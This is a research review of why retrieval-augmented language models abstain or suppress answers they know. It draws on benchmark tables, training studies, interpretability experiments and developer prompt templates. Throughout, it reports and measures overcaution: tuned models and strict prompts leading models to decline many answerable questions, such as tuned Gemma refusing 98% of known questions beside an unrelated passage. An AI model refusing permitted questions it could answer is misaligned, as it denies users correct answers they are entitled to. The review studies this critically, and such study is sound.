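To test whether models abstain on the right questions, Thakur and colleagues included 700 answerable questions and 300 unanswerable ones in DeclineCraft, their Minecraft benchmark. The answerable questions draw on a collection of wiki pages as they stood on March 31, 2025. The unanswerable ones, such as how much protection copper horse armor gives, concern later additions to the game. The collection describes leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor, so a search returns passages that look relevant but lack the answer.

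They ran 27 models, 13 of them both with and without a reasoning step, which makes 40 configurations. They used three measures:

- Correct Abstention Rate is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model admits that it lacks the answer. Claiming that the item doesn't exist does not count.
- Answerable Attempt Rate is the share of answerable questions that the model tries to answer.
- Answer Accuracy is the average score on answerable questions, with half credit for partly correct answers and none for abstentions.

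The table gives averages over the 40 configurations. The third row is what remains after the first two. I did no new model runs for the table.

| | No retrieval | One search | Up to three searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable: admits lacking the answer | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Unanswerable: denies that the item exists | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Unanswerable: gives an answer | 50.5% | 29.8% | 36.1% |
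| Answerable: attempts an answer | 90.6% | 97.3% | 97.9% |
| Answerable: accuracy | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

With one search, models attempted more of the answerable questions and declined more of the unanswerable ones. Pan and colleagues' tests showed that a more cautious prompt alone usually can't do both. But adding documents also changed the wording of the prompt. Without retrieval, the set phrase for declining began "I do not know the answer", and with retrieval it began "The provided context does not contain the answer". Models may use the second phrase more readily, so the documents may not account for all of the improvement.

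Further searches undid part of the gain in abstention and barely improved accuracy. GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained after one search when asked about the types of "Sulfur Cube", a creature added after the cutoff. After more searches, it found a page about the Magma Cube and described that creature instead. Retrieving ten passages at once instead of five also lowered the abstention rate, from 56.8% to 51.7% in the 11 models tested, so the extra text may cause part of the drop.

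Larger models answered more accurately, but neither larger nor newer models were better at abstaining when they lacked the answer. Without retrieval, turning on the reasoning step lowered the abstention rate by 14 points on average, and claims that the item didn't exist replaced just over half of the abstentions lost. With one search, reasoning had no clear overall effect, but it raised the share of answerable questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted from 78.7% to 96.0% and its accuracy from 56.8% to 69.7%. Without reasoning, for example, that model declined to name the mob that scares cave spiders even though, according to its top passage, they "are scared of armadillos".

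Thakur and colleagues also tested a strict prompt from another benchmark on nine configurations, with one passage per question. The models declined 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions. They also declined 33% to 78% of the answerable ones, compared with 5% to 19% under the permissive prompt. Only 46% of the answerable questions came with the passage that contained the answer, so the models followed the prompt's instructions in many of these abstentions.

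### Models trained to answer only from documents

Training can build the restriction into a model's weights. Trust-Align (Song and colleagues, 2025) teaches a model to answer only from the retrieved documents and to abstain if they don't state the answer. It uses preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt and makes the preferred reply more likely. Thakur and colleagues compared two Trust-Align models with the Qwen2.5 models they were trained from, using one search and the permissive prompt.

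| Model | Correct abstention | Answerable questions attempted | Accuracy | Accuracy on attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35.7% | about 98% | 49.1% | 50.3% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 22.7% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.0% | about 96% | 57.9% | 60.5% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 24.5% | 57.4% |

(Dividing accuracy by accuracy on attempts gives the two approximate figures.)

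Accuracy fell by more than half, almost entirely because the models abstained more. They were about as accurate as before on the questions they attempted. The original models had scored 43.2% and 52.4% on the answerable questions that the Trust-Align models declined.

Here too, whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the penalty *k* for a wrong answer. If every false denial and unsupported answer counts as wrong, Trust-Align 3B scores higher than its original model on these questions when *k* is above about 0.5, and Trust-Align 7B does so when *k* is above about 1. A set with fewer unanswerable questions would raise both thresholds.

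DeclineCraft gives credit for answers from memory, which Trust-Align trains models to withhold. This difference in goals can't easily explain most of the loss, though. The search returned the source passage for 91% of the answerable questions, so a model that answered only from documents could have attempted far more than 44% of them. Much of the loss looks like models declining questions that the retrieved passages covered, rather than suppressed memory, although some answers required inference from the passage and Minecraft may be unlike the training material.

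The permissive prompt did not reverse this, perhaps partly because of its wording. The instruction was to decline if "the provided context or your own knowledge" lacked the answer. This could be read to mean declining whenever the context lacked the answer, even if the model could have answered from its own knowledge.

Most of the apparent gain from training a third model, Abstain-R1 3B, came from its prompt. Its developers used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen2.5 3B to say "I don't know" and state what information is missing. With its own prompt, Abstain-R1 correctly abstained on 87.7% of the unanswerable questions, 52 points more than the original model without that prompt. The prompt alone raised the original model's rate by 40 points, to 75.7%, and training added the other 12. Training only slightly reduced attempts on answerable questions, from 75.9% to 73.1%.

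### Abstention that depends on an explicit instruction

A model may also learn to abstain only when the prompt mentions abstaining. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two small models with a reward of 1 for a correct short answer, 0.1 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. They deducted 0.2 for a badly formatted reply. Under this scheme, answering has a higher expected reward than declining whenever the chance of being right is above 10%, which corresponds to a penalty of about 0.11 on the scale used above.

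Even this small reward for declining to answer greatly reduced wrong answers, with little loss of correct ones. In one version of the training, Qwen3 4B's wrong answers on TriviaQA fell from 65.9% to 28.9%, while its correct answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4%. The training data included other TriviaQA questions, which may have helped. On the harder SimpleQA questions, wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 13.0% and correct answers fell from 2.7% to 1.8%.

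In a separate experiment, only half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" if a question was unanswerable. When the researchers then tested the model without that instruction, its accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero. It had learned to abstain in response to the instruction, not to recognize unanswerable questions in general. The researchers recommend putting an explicit instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives the model.

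This may be because reinforcement learning can strengthen only replies that the model sometimes produces. If the model almost never declined to answer without being invited to, it would rarely have received the reward for declining. Whatever the cause, the result supports the idea that a phrase can trigger abstention, and suggests that training creates or strengthens this link. The same phrase could therefore suppress many answers in one model and few in another.

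### Training models to use memory when retrieval fails

Other researchers, including Sun and colleagues (Divide-Then-Align) and Shin and colleagues (ERA), train models to keep using what they know when the documents are unhelpful. Trust-Align would have the model abstain on these "Known-Noisy" questions. Ordinary tuning data may teach models little about whether to answer or abstain in such cases, since the examples Goyal and colleagues analyze have context that agrees with the right answer.

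*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to a related problem, wrong documents in the prompt. Its method, Knowledgeable-R1, rewards the model for answering from memory when the context would mislead it. On questions the model could answer without documents, accuracy with wrong documents was on average 22.89% higher than after standard reinforcement learning with retrieval. Performance with correct documents stayed stable, and the method also helped when only some of the retrieved text was relevant.

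That figure covers only questions the model could already answer correctly from memory, so it overstates the benefit for a typical mix of questions. On other questions, a model that favors its memory over a document may reject an accurate document because it conflicts with a wrong answer from memory, as happened when Setiawan used closed-book answers to check passages.

Training of this kind also does not settle what the model should do under a strict prompt. To suit both kinds of prompt, a model would have to fall back on memory under a permissive one and abstain under a strict one. The experiment with and without the "I don't know" instruction suggests that models can learn to make abstention depend on the prompt, although the researchers had hoped that abstention would not depend on it.

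## Measurements inside the model

When a model declines to answer, its reply doesn't show whether it recalled the answer and withheld it or never recalled it. The numbers the model computes before it replies provide more evidence. Researchers have found a signal in them that switches models between using the context and using memory, and other signals that track confidence. But most of their tests used either no documents or documents that stated an answer. They therefore provide little evidence about documents that don't state one, which is the case where a strict prompt lowers accuracy the most.

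### Reading and altering a model's activity

A language model represents each token of its prompt as a list of numbers, the hidden state, which every layer updates. In Qwen3 8B, the list has 4,096 numbers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token's list separately and seems to hold much of what the model remembers. The last token's hidden state is especially useful to researchers because the model uses it to choose the first word of its reply.

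Most of these studies use one or more of three techniques:

- A probe predicts something about a run, such as whether the answer will be right, from the hidden state. A simple way to build one is to average the hidden states from runs with right answers, do the same for wrong answers, and subtract. The result is a direction, and any new hidden state gets a score for how far it lies along it.
- Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the hidden state during a run, to test whether the reply changes.
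- Patching copies part of the activity from one run into another. If the two prompts differ only in an instruction and the copy changes the answer, the copied part carries the instruction's effect.

A probe can detect information inside a model even if the model never uses it. Steering and patching test whether the information affects the reply.

### A switch between context and memory

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, used patching to find where a model chooses between the context and its own knowledge. Each test has two prompts that differ only in one instruction. For example, both state that "The capital of France is London" and ask for the capital of France. The right reply is London if the instruction is "Only listen to the context" and Paris if it is "Ignore the context". A model gets credit only if it gives the right reply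 to both.

They fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on such prompts until it answered 95% of pairs correctly. Then they ran both prompts and copied the attention output at the last token from one run into the other. Copying layers 12 to 16 was enough to change the answer from London to Paris, or from Paris to London.

The researchers decoded the hidden state at every layer to test whether layers 12 to 16 carried the answer itself or only the choice of source. They found that "London" stayed improbable until after layer 24. They infer that layers 12 to 16 record which source to use and that later layers retrieve the answer from it.

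Next, they looked for a single direction *u*, of length 1, that holds this choice in the hidden state after layer 16. If *h*<sub>t</sub> is the hidden state in the run they alter and *h*<sub>s</sub> is the one they copy from, the altered state is

*h*<sub>t</sub> − (*u* · *h*<sub>t</sub>)*u* + (*u* · *h*<sub>s</sub>)*u*.

The second term removes the run's own component along *u*, and the third inserts the other run's component. The researchers adjusted *u* to make the other run's answer as likely as possible after this swap. Suppose the component is 5 in the London run and −5 in the Paris run. Replacing 5 with −5 in the London run should make the model answer "Paris", even though the rest of the hidden state is unchanged and the prompt still tells the model to use only the context.

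Finally, they deleted the instruction and set the component by hand, to 6 for answers from the context and −6 for answers from memory. The fine-tuned model then gave both right answers for 83% of pairs, compared with 95% with written instructions.

The same direction also worked in some related models. An instruction-tuned Llama without the extra fine-tuning reached 73%, far more than with written instructions. With ten worked examples in its prompt, the base model outperformed the steered fine-tuned model, but it scored 0% without them. Steering had little effect on a fine-tuned version of the base model. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Across versions of Llama, accuracy on the task correlated strongly (0.908) with how far apart the two instructions pushed the component.

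Steering brings back "Paris" while the false sentence is still in the prompt, so the sentence has not erased the memory. If the model selects its source before it retrieves the answer, an instruction to use only the context may prevent "Paris" from reaching the last token, rather than suppress it there. That would partly answer the question that outputs alone can't settle. But the researchers decoded only the last token, so the model may have recalled the answer at an earlier one, such as "France".

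The experiment also doesn't test what happens when the context lacks an answer and the model can abstain, which is when a strict prompt loses the most answers. Steering towards the context worked best when the model could copy the answer, and less well when it had to calculate the answer from what the context stated.

### One direction or several

Measuring reliance on context and memory along a single direction assumes that relying more on one means relying less on the other. Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025) argue in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* that this assumption fails when the two sources agree, when each supplies part of the answer, or when the context is irrelevant. They tested versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral similar to those above. Scores along a single direction overlapped for all these cases and averaged close to zero.

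They replaced it with two perpendicular directions, one for each source. Setting the two components by hand gave the same answer as a written instruction in 83% to 96% of cases. They also steered 450 replies to retrieval tasks. Lowering the memory component cut the number of replies with hallucinations from 243 to 202, and raising the context component as well cut it to 193. Raising the context component alone gave 221, which may be due to chance. (The paper prints a *p*-value of 0.048 from Fisher's exact test, but these counts give about 0.16.)

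Two directions, unlike a single switch, allow for a state in which the model draws on neither source. A strict prompt requires this when the passages are off-topic. Islam and colleagues did not test whether the model is in that state when it abstains.

*What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) adds evidence that models handle context and recalled facts separately. It reports an experiment on Qwen3 8B that scrambled the 205 of 4,096 hidden-state dimensions with the least direct effect on the choice of word. Scrambling them in layers 16 to 19 made the model much less likely to follow the context but left its recall of facts largely intact. Scrambling a control set, matched to do the same general damage, harmed both. Using the context therefore depends partly on activity that recall doesn't need, though this activity may spread over many dimensions.

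### Suppressing memory on purpose

Some researchers want to prevent models from answering from memory. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, start from cases in which a model contradicts an accurate passage because it remembers something false. A feed-forward layer's output is a weighted sum,

FFN(*x*) = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *a*<sub>*j*</sub>*v*<sub>*j*</sub>,

where each *v*<sub>*j*</sub> is a list of numbers fixed in training and *a*<sub>*j*</sub> is how strongly the input *x* activates it. In Llama 3 8B, they counted the share of activations above zero. In layers 20 to 29, that share was higher for answers that contradicted the passage than for answers that agreed with it.

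The extra activity may be a sign of false memories rather than a general reliance on memory. To build both groups, the researchers took the answer that the model gave most consistently in closed-book tests and checked it against an accurate passage, so the answers that contradict the passage are also false.

The method sets the activations to zero in the eight layers with the largest difference, then trains a small add-on that favors the passage. On six sets of questions that the model had answered wrongly from memory, it raised the share of replies that matched the passage from 63.4% to 69.5% and lowered the share that matched the model's false memory from 10.9% to 6.2%. Setting the activations to zero without the extra training produced most of the change, with shares of 68.6% and 6.3%.

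ParamMute deliberately produces the suppression that a strict prompt causes. The table shows the perplexity of the correct answer, which measures how badly the model predicts it. A perplexity of 28 is equivalent to giving each token of the answer a probability of 1 in 28.

| Model | Without the passage | With the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.4 | 7.4 |
| Layers silenced | 261.9 | 46.9 |
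| Layers silenced, then trained | effectively infinite | 1.6 |

After training, the model predicts the answer very well from the passage but has almost no chance of producing it from memory. It would suit a system with reliable documents, but in a system whose searches often fail, it would lose the Known-Noisy answers even if the prompt allowed it to answer from memory. The experiment can't show how many, because it left out the questions the model could answer correctly from memory.

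Silencing these layers does more than block recall. The second row shows that it also made the model worse at predicting an answer that was in its context. Huang and colleagues did not measure whether a strict prompt reduces activity in the same layers.

They compared their method with prompts, one of which presented the passage as an opinion and told the model to answer from it. On average across the six sets, this prompt reduced replies from memory to 7.9%, but it also reduced replies that matched the passage, from 63.4% to 55.6%. Wang and colleagues measured a similar loss with a differently worded prompt when the context stated the answer.

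### Confidence and abstention

The experiments so far concern the choice between sources, but a model might also abstain because it is unsure of its answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, using four-choice versions of SimpleQA questions and no documents. They first made GPT-4o choose an answer and measured its confidence as the probability it gave that choice, after a statistical correction. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option to abstain and a warning that "It's better to be safe than sorry." In a separate experiment, they steered Gemma 3 27B towards low or high confidence. The correct and wrong shares for Gemma are calculated from its reported accuracy and abstention rates.

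| Condition | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no option to abstain | 63.7% | 36.3% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, with the option and warning | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% |
| Gemma, steered towards low confidence | 19.8% | 13.7% | 66.5% |
| Gemma, steered towards high confidence | 49.9% | 43.1% | 7.0% |

GPT-4o's earlier confidence was about ten times as strong a predictor of whether it would abstain as the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily a search could find relevant material. At a confidence of about 77%, the model was as likely to abstain as to answer.

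But GPT-4o made poor use of this signal. If one of its correct answers and one of its wrong answers are picked at random, the correct one has the higher confidence 90% of the time. The model answered 43% of the questions, and 69% of those answers were right. If it had answered the 43% with the highest confidence instead, about 90% would have been right. Pan and colleagues found much the same when they measured how well refusals track errors.

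Kumaran and colleagues built the steering direction for Gemma by taking the difference between the average hidden states from 25 correct answers with high confidence and 25 with low confidence. Adding or subtracting a small multiple of this direction moved the abstention rate between 7.0% and 66.5% on 500 other questions. They attribute about two-thirds of this effect to shifts in confidence and about a quarter to a change in the confidence threshold for answering.

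Steering clearly changes abstention, but it is less clear that it changes confidence. "High confidence" here meant a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so a direction built from that gap may only encode the tendency to abstain. The measured "shift in confidence" also includes the probability of abstaining, so it overlaps with the outcome it is meant to explain. A cleaner test would use a direction built from runs without an option to abstain.

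Steering the model from low to high confidence raised the share of correct answers by about 30 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by about 29. About half of the abstentions that steering turned into answers therefore became correct answers, so steering towards higher confidence raises the score only if the penalty *k* for a wrong answer is below about 1.

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) computed a correctness direction that doesn't depend on an abstention option. They gave six open models (7 to 70 billion parameters) trivia questions and recorded the hidden state at the end of each question, before the model wrote anything. The direction is the average hidden state before right answers minus the average before wrong ones. For Llama 3.3 70B, a question the model later answered correctly scored higher along this direction than one it got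 wrong in 83% of random pairs. The same direction reached 88% on questions about which country a city is in, but was no better than chance on arithmetic word problems.

Some models replied "I don't know" even though the prompt urged them to answer. The questions that drew this reply scored lowest, below even those the models tried and got wrong. The researchers had counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer when they constructed the direction, which partly explains the low scores. But it doesn't explain why these questions scored below the others that the models got wrong, so an unprompted "I don't know" probably reflects real uncertainty.

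Another direction indicates whether the context contains the answer. In *You Only Pass Once*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) found it by subtracting the average hidden state for insufficient passages from the average for sufficient ones. In Qwen2.5 7B, scores along this direction classified 82.5% of passages correctly, compared with 71.3% when they asked the model directly. The cutoff was easy to set because exactly half the passages were sufficient, but a working system would not know the proportion in advance.

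Together, these two directions cover both questions behind the four cases: whether the model knows the answer and whether the context contains it. Models therefore seem to carry much of the information needed to tell a Known-Noisy question from an Unknown-Noisy one, though this does not show that they use it under a strict prompt.

### Known names and default refusal

A model may detect whether a subject is familiar before it can evaluate its answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such recognition with sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a hidden state into many directions, only a few of them active at once. Some directions became active for names that the model could recall facts about, and others for names it could not. The researchers found these directions in the base model, but the same directions also affected when the chat version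 refused to answer. Steering along them could make a model refuse questions about things it knew, or invent facts about things it didn't.

These directions also disrupted the attention that normally carries facts from a name to the last token. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) identifies two separate groups of dimensions that hold recalled facts in Qwen2.5 1.5B. It suggests that the model recalls a fact while reading a name, and attention then copies it to other tokens. If so, a model could recall "San Francisco 49ers" at the word "Kaepernick" without the team's name reaching the last token, where the reply begins. This would be a third possibility, besides the model withholding a fact it recalled or never recalling it.

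In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) report a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They used circuit tracing, a method from Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues that replaces a model's feed-forward parts with easier-to-interpret imitations and maps how these influence one another. They found that the model refuses to answer by default and that recognizing the subject of a question turns the refusal off. In an example in Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines one about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. If the model recognizes a name but lacks the requested fact, the refusal can still turn off, and the model makes up an answer.

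An instruction can bring the refusal back even when the model knows the answer. In a study on Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for such work, researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the square root of 27. With no system prompt, the model correctly answered 3√3. When the system prompt began "You are a preschool student", it replied "I don't know!" and suggested playing with blocks. The researchers traced a circuit that they think contributes to this reply.

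This is the closest internal study of an instruction that suppresses a known answer, but it covers only one question and uses a role instruction rather than a grounding instruction. A preschooler wouldn't know the answer, so suppressing it was consistent with the role.

### Known questions with unhelpful passages

Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, came closest to testing the situation in which a strict prompt makes a model miss questions it could otherwise answer. They chose questions that each model had answered correctly with no documents, then added one passage that was relevant, related but unhelpful, or unrelated. The table shows their results for Gemma 3 27B on 150 such questions from TriviaQA.

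| Passage | Base: correct | Base: abstained | Tuned: correct | Tuned: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 92.4% | 3.4% | 90.4% | 3.1% |
| Related but unhelpful | 79.5% | 4.7% | 8.5% | 61.8% |
| Unrelated | 89.4% | 3.8% | 1.7% | 97.6% |

An unrelated passage had little effect on the base model's answers, but with one the tuned model answered almost none of its known questions correctly. The loss was smaller in two other tuned models, Llama 4 and Qwen3-Next 80B, which still answered 39% and 34% of their known TriviaQA questions correctly.

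Yeh and Li also compared the last token's hidden state with and without the passage. In tuned models, an unrelated passage shifted this state much more than a relevant one did, and the models usually abstained when the shift was large. In the base models, the large shift mostly disappeared. They conclude that tuned models detect an uninformative context and enter a "refusal mode".

A large shift in the final layer is weak evidence for this, because that layer's output determines the first word of the reply. A model about to write "The document does not" will have a different final state from one about to write a name, whatever the reason for abstaining. Late-layer measurements of the "Unknown" option have a similar weakness.

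The earlier layers are more informative. In Llama 4, unrelated passages were distinguishable from the others by layer 23, while related but unhelpful passages began to separate from relevant ones only around layer 35, and never did so completely. The model thus seems to represent a mismatch between passage and question well before it replies. This fits Luo and colleagues' finding that the hidden state contains information about whether a passage is sufficient.

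Yeh and Li used the same retrieval instruction throughout and didn't report its wording, so their comparison can't separate the effect of the passage from the effect of an instruction to rely on it. The base model may have kept its answers because the passage didn't distract it, or because it didn't follow the instruction.

### Obedience or uncertainty

The switch between sources supports the idea that models fail to give answers they know because they follow the prompt. An instruction changes a signal midway through the model, which changes the answer, and reversing the signal restores the remembered answer. Low confidence better explains why a model abstains on questions it can't answer reliably, especially when no instruction forbids it from using memory. But it doesn't explain well why the tuned Gemma model abstained on 98% of the questions it had just answered correctly, unless the passage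 or the instruction itself lowers the model's confidence.

That possibility remains open because none of these studies compares a model's internal activity on the same known question with and without a standard grounding instruction. Such a test would give a model questions it answers correctly closed-book, each with the same off-topic passage, under a strict and a permissive prompt with the same answer format. The instruction would have to come before the question. A model processes text left to right, so an instruction placed afterwards couldn't affect the hidden state at the end of the question, where Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues measured correctness.

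If the model is obeying the instruction, the correctness score should stay high under the strict prompt, and copying the context-or-memory component from the permissive run should restore the answer. If the prompt makes the model less sure, the score should fall, and steering the model towards higher confidence should restore the answer. Researchers could also check whether the model still recognizes the subject and whether the recalled fact reaches the last token. Even if the results clearly pointed to obedience, the fact could still be affecting the reply, since models told to forget recent events still made forecasts that reflected them.

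## Studies of whole retrieval systems and the prompts they ship with

In most of the experiments above, researchers chose the documents, so the results don't show how often a working system fails on questions its model could answer alone. Studies of complete systems, in which a search finds the documents, come closer to measuring this. But the cause is harder to identify in these studies, because adding retrieval changes both the documents and the instructions.

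### Known answers lost in a chemistry system

*When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* tested 11 models on 1,186 chemistry questions that take one to four steps of reasoning. Each model answered first with no documents and then in a system that could search up to five times. After each search, the model either wrote another query or stopped. Once it stopped, a final step composed the answer. Average accuracy was 37.2% without documents and 80.9% with the search system.

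The study's Parametric Suppression Rate measures the known answers lost along the way:

PSR = (questions right without documents but wrong with retrieval) / (questions right without documents).

The rate averaged 6.7%. The table shows the four models whose rates the text reports, with approximate counts calculated from the percentages.

| Model | Right without documents | Of these, wrong with retrieval | PSR | Newly right with retrieval |
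|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 383 | 54 | 14.1% | 564 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 298 | 35 | 11.7% | 572 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 475 | 16 | 3.4% | 581 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 445 | 12 | 2.7% | 569 |

Even Mistral Large gained about ten answers for each one it lost. These losses are far smaller than those in Yeh and Li's test, where a tuned model lost nearly all its known answers when given an unrelated passage. The main reason is that this system's searches usually found useful evidence.

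Some of the losses may be due to chance. The study counted an answer as known after one correct run and did not rerun the models without documents to see how many answers would change anyway. When Qi and colleagues merely lengthened mathematics problems, models failed 5.4% of those they had previously solved. Chemistry questions may be more or less stable, but a 3% loss rate could easily occur without any suppression.

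The rate also counts a model as suppressed whether it declined to answer or named the wrong compound, because the grader marked each reply only as true or false.

### How much the instruction contributed

The system's final step "answers strictly from the provided passages", according to the paper, which does not print the prompt. This instruction could suppress known answers, but it isn't among the three causes the paper proposes. It proposes that tuned models rely more on supplied text than on their own knowledge, that conflicting or incomplete evidence makes a model less confident in a correct answer, and that an irrelevant early result misdirects later searches. The study did not test any of these causes separately.

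Some indirect evidence suggests that misleading documents matter. The search got stuck on a chemical family similar to the right one in 24% of questions for Mistral Large and 22% for Llama, the highest shares of any model. These two models also had the highest reported suppression rates. In one example, the system retrieved a passage containing the answer, N-heterocyclic carbenes, but kept searching for phosphines, which the passage also mentioned, and gave phosphines as its answer. On questions the models had not known, accuracy was 31% when the search got stuck this way and 85% when it didn't.

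The paper attributes the Claude models' low rates to an ability to ignore irrelevant passages and rely on memory instead. Better searches could also explain the low rates, since each model writes its own queries. Among the multi-step questions whose answers each model already knew, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found evidence for every step in 90% of cases, compared with 80% for Mistral Large and 65% for Llama.

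The counts also limit how much the strict instruction can have suppressed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's searches left gaps in the evidence for 29 multi-step questions that it knew. It lost only 12 known answers in total, so it must have answered at least 17 of those 29 correctly. By the same calculation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept at least 23 of 39 such answers, and Llama at least 37 of 72. Either the incomplete evidence was often enough to produce the answer, or the models used their memory despite the instruction. (Mistral Large lost 54 known answers and had 55 questions with gaps, so the calculation reveals almost nothing about it.)

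GPT-5 seems to have followed the search instructions least. On 124 of the 390 multi-step questions that it knew, it stopped after the first, compulsory search although evidence was still missing. No other model did this on more than 25 questions. The paper rightly treats this as a failure to comply, but a model that skips the search and answers from memory also avoids replacing a good answer with a bad search result.

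The study did not rerun the lost questions with the same passages under a matched permissive prompt, so the suppression rate is at best a rough upper bound on how much the instruction lowered this system's accuracy.

### When documents make models abstain less

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that models abstained less often when given documents and a strict prompt to answer "using only the provided search results". The abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. If strict prompts cause abstention, we might have expected these rates to rise. The researchers suggest that any context at all may make a model more confident, and so more likely to give a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

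To find out whether such errors came from missing evidence, they divided questions by whether the context was sufficient. They called a context sufficient if it supported a plausible answer, true or not. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for a question about Ali's country, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the context adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. A passage that puts the Eiffel Tower in Madrid would be sufficient for a question about the tower's location, so the test can't detect false documents. Its advantage is that it doesn't require the true answer, which a working system wouldn't have.

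People used this definition to label 115 difficult question-context pairs. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one example, agreed with their labels on 93% of them. The table shows how three models answered the same questions.

| Model | Context | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Sufficient | 84.1% | 14.3% | 1.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Insufficient | 9.6% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
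| GPT-4o | Sufficient | 82.5% | 12.7% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o | Insufficient | 23.1% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Sufficient | 85.7% | 3.2% | 11.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Insufficient | 9.6% | 36.5% | 53.8% |

All three models abstained much more often when the context was insufficient, as expected from the experiments with strict prompts. Adding documents can still lower the overall abstention rate, because they contain the answers to many questions on which the model would otherwise have abstained.

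The total abstention rate can't show whether a strict prompt is suppressing knowledge. Suppose a model knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions and abstains on the other 60. A search then covers 70 of the 100, and the model obeys a strict prompt perfectly. It abstains on 30 questions, half as many as before. But if it knew the answers to 12 of those 30, the prompt has suppressed 12 correct answers.

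The prompts may also account for part of the fall in abstention. Joren and colleagues print a closed-book prompt only for Mistral 7B, and it invites the model to reply "I don't know" when uncertain. The prompt they gave the larger models with documents does not. If the larger models received that invitation in the closed-book test, removing it could have reduced abstention by itself.

Mistral's results are easier to interpret because it received the same invitation with and without documents. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, documents lowered its abstention rate from 29.8% to 11.8%. On HotpotQA, they raised it slightly, from 7.6% to 9.2%. Its rate of wrong answers fell from 63.6% to 59.4% on MuSiQue and from 60.4% to 44.2% on HotpotQA, so documents don't always lead to more errors.

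Gemini's 100% figure also needs careful interpretation. It matches the model's closed-book result on FreshQA, which includes questions whose answers change over time, and it is reasonable for a model without documents to decline those. In DeclineCraft, by contrast, a single search made models more likely to respond that they had no answer, though the prompt wording also changed.

The models still drew on memory for some answers despite the restriction to search results. On FreshQA, MuSiQue and HotpotQA, the three large models answered between 33% and 61% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Joren and colleagues think that knowledge from training explains most of these correct answers. Others were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, or combined an incomplete passage with facts the model knew. For example, one passage listed the actresses in a film but not their television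 roles, so the model had to supply the role.

A system that abstained whenever the context was insufficient would therefore lose many correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of its confidence, and abstained when the combined score was low. For Gemini, GPT and Gemma models, this raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2% to 10%. The abstention rule belongs outside the prompt, in a separate step that decides whether to show the answer, so a designer can adjust the cutoff without rewording the prompt.

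### The instructions that developers copy

Many developers start from prompts that software companies publish. LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, has a tutorial on retrieval systems. As of May 31, 2026, the tutorial's prompt for a search agent told the model to "say that you don't know" if the retrieved text lacked relevant information. The prompt for a simpler system, which always searches once, had a similar rule. Neither prompt told the model to answer only from the retrieved text, but on Known-Noisy questions, both required it to say it didn't know an answer that it knew.

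LangChain's *system_template*, an older stock prompt, was still in the toolkit's "classic" package on February 21, 2026. It tells the model to use the context and, if it doesn't know the answer, to say so rather than "make up an answer". Because the prompt tells the model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer, not when the context lacks it, a model could reasonably take this as permission to answer from memory, although the prompt doesn't explicitly give it.

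Other companies' examples are stricter. DataStax's *Generate Prompt* recommends starting with an instruction to answer "based only on the supplied context", which it describes as LangChain's basic template. In a course from the database company Neo4j, a prompt in *Answer Generation Chain* adds "Do not use your pre-trained knowledge." The course's prompt for *Authoritative Answers* tells the model that it "must never doubt" the context or correct it from memory. A model that obeyed this prompt would repeat any error in the database.

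| Prompt | Use of the context | When to decline | Model's own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain, older stock prompt | Use it | The model doesn't know | Not mentioned |
| LangChain, tutorial | Use it | The context lacks relevant information | No fallback |
| DataStax | Use only this | The model doesn't know | Excluded by "only" |
| Neo4j, general answers | Use only this | The model doesn't know | Forbidden |
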